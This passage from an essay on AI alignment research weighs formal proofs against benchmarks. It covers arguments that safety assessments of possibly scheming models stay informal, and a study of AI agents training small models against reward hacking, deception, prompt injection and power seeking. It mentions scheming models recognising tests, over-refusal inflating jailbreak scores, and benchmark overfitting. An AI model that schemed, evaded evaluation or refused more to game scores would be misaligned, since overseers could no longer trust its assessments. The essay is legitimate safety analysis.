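None of the seven cases includes such a definition. The Manifund applicant, who wanted to write safety theory in Lean, conceded that there isn't a good mathematical definition of "safe". Winer observes that no concise set of rules has captured morality, and suggests that the AI system instead help users stay safe and learn about the world, leaving hard questions to the judgement of their future selves. A specification could then refer to a person's later judgement instead of listing values. It would also have to exclude cases where the system had manipulated that judgement, and nobody has written that condition either.

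The rules behind money, contracts and voting are a more promising place to start, because people designed these institutions and have already written down many of their rules. *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a post on LessWrong, proposes formalizing these rules and proving that new social protocols work. But a reader replied that which properties of a social system are desirable depends on philosophical questions about values and agency, and doubted that people would answer them in time.

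Miranda acknowledges that Gödel's theorem limits what anyone can prove, but suggests that this may matter less if reality is continuous. That is doubtful, because the theorem is about formal systems such as Lean, where a proof is a finite string of symbols even when its subject is continuous. In the seven cases, though, missing definitions have been a much bigger obstacle than unprovable truths.

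More importantly, the essay also concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, so people still have to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. Miranda thinks people are equipped to do this.

### The case that the final judgement stays informal

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that people can do it reliably. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. At every stage, somebody has to combine all the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. They set aside the danger of sabotage and argue that the plan could fail even with agents that have no hidden aims. Their premises are roughly these:

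1. The assessment has to give an accurate probability, and developers will deploy the new agent if the risk looks low.
2. Making the assessment involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Errors in AI-written research will be harder for people to find than errors in human research.
4. Developers can't rely on later experience to correct a mistake, because the first clear sign of it may be a catastrophe.

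The most important fuzzy tasks are judging how relevant a test is and combining pieces of evidence whose errors may be connected. Relevance is a problem because researchers can't safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, and have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty.

A small calculation shows how much those connections can matter. Suppose a new model initially has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten papers each report a reassuring result about it. An honest model would always produce a reassuring result, while a scheming model would do so half the time. If the results are independent for a scheming model, it would pass all ten with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1% after the ten papers.

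Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. Overall, a scheming model then passes all ten tests with probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024 ≈ 0.101, and the risk is about 9%. The estimate of 0.1% is about 90 times too low, even though every paper can be correct within its stated assumptions. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would barely change the risk.

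Lean could verify this arithmetic, but somebody has to notice that the papers share a theory and estimate the chance that it is wrong, here 10%. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents with the same weights and training data may share mistakes, that connections between papers are harder to see when there are more papers, and that training on human approval teaches agents to make the mistakes people miss.

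The debate safety case has the same problem, because a doubt about the judges could weaken several parts of it at once. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing debate protocols don't solve this because they assume that combining the answers to smaller questions is straightforward.

Different checkers in formal methods have also had the same error. For example, the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was in both Lean's kernel and another checker. Programmers could fix the kernel afterwards, but a developer who deploys a scheming system may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

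The argument also gives a reason to want more theorems. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, meaning that experts can agree on whether the answer is correct, and note that an assessment based on fewer pieces of evidence is easier to get right. A proof with a million steps adds only one piece of evidence, because the kernel has checked how the steps fit together. But if ten theorems all assumed reliable human judges, a single bias in those judges could undermine all ten.

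Their weakest premise is that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones. Their reasons are plausible, but they haven't measured the size of the effect, though they propose experiments to do so. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, and scoring it by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could then read the short version. This would turn part of a fuzzy task into a scored one, although a summary could score well by being faithful to research that might be wrong.

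Both sides accept that a kernel can check proofs and that people must check whether the formal statements match what was intended, but they disagree about how well people will do this. The record of Formal Conjectures supports Bowkis and colleagues, since errors got past its expert reviewers. It also gives Miranda some support, because provers keep exposing such errors, though provers would help less with a new definition of honesty.

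### Automated researchers scored on benchmarks

The August study is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, and it uses no formal definitions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, chose ten kinds of misbehaviour for which public tests already existed. For each one, they gave five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

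Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short description of a training method and submitted the code for it. If a monitor approved the code, that code trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents couldn't use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, but they could read each other's results.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests, and the study combined their results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, its score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 40%. If it closes none of the gap on one test, its score is zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

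| Misbehaviour | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Grants a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
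| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of these problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The best human idea closed 10% of the gap on jailbreaks and 12% on sycophancy. On three problems, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

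Chen and colleagues don't treat the agents' and researchers' results as directly comparable, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts per problem. Still, agents can try many ideas cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

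The gains partly carried over to new tests. The top method for each problem beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. An AI auditor then wrote new conversations to provoke the misbehaviour, and an AI judge rated the worst moment from 1 (safe) to 10. The average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The drop for deception is just over a quarter of the way to a perfect 1, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

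Whether methods transferred to other benchmarks depended on using several tests. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, refusing more was an easy way to score well. On one benchmark, the methods that passed a check for excessive refusal closed 43.1% of the gap, while those that failed it closed 95.2%.

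The ability checks were also fairly weak, because they could miss a drop of about 11 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following precise instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points.

A final experiment was closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, so its result is weaker evidence of transfer than the other agents' results on tests they never saw.

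### What scores and theorems each cover

Benchmarks can measure behaviour that nobody knows how to define. No theorem in the seven cases is about sycophancy, but researchers can collect examples of it and ask a person or an AI judge to recognize it. Benchmarks also work on large trained models, whereas the proofs about accuracy cover tiny ones. A researcher who improves a score has usually changed how a real model behaves, which most of the theorems about debate or circuits have not done.

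A theorem covers cases that nobody tested. The benchmarks in the August study averaged about 200 examples each. If a model passes all 200, its true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With a million such questions a day, that would be up to 15,000 failures a day. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* makes the same point about software, where no finite set of tests can show that a program is correct on every input.

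Researchers also learn little from scores about rare or unknown failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an automated researcher has nothing to improve if no benchmark exists, and that harder problems may appear only during tasks that last for days. They limit their conclusions to failures that public tests or automated audits can measure. A scheming model might recognize the benchmark as a test. A theorem about the model's weights wouldn't have that weakness, but researchers would first have to define scheming.

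Turning a benchmark into a theorem, as Anthropic did with fuzz tests, would probably not work for a useful chatbot. If the judge is a fixed AI model and all randomness is switched off, the statement "for every prompt of up to 1,000 words, the judge rates the chatbot's answer as honest" is completely precise, because the chatbot and the judge are both ordinary programs. But the statement is probably false, since at least one of so many prompts almost certainly makes the chatbot lie or confuses the judge. If it were true, a proof would have to follow two large networks through every possible input, and the errors that Gross and colleagues met in tiny networks would build up much faster. Even a proved theorem would only cover the judge's ratings, and the judge can be wrong about whether an answer is honest.
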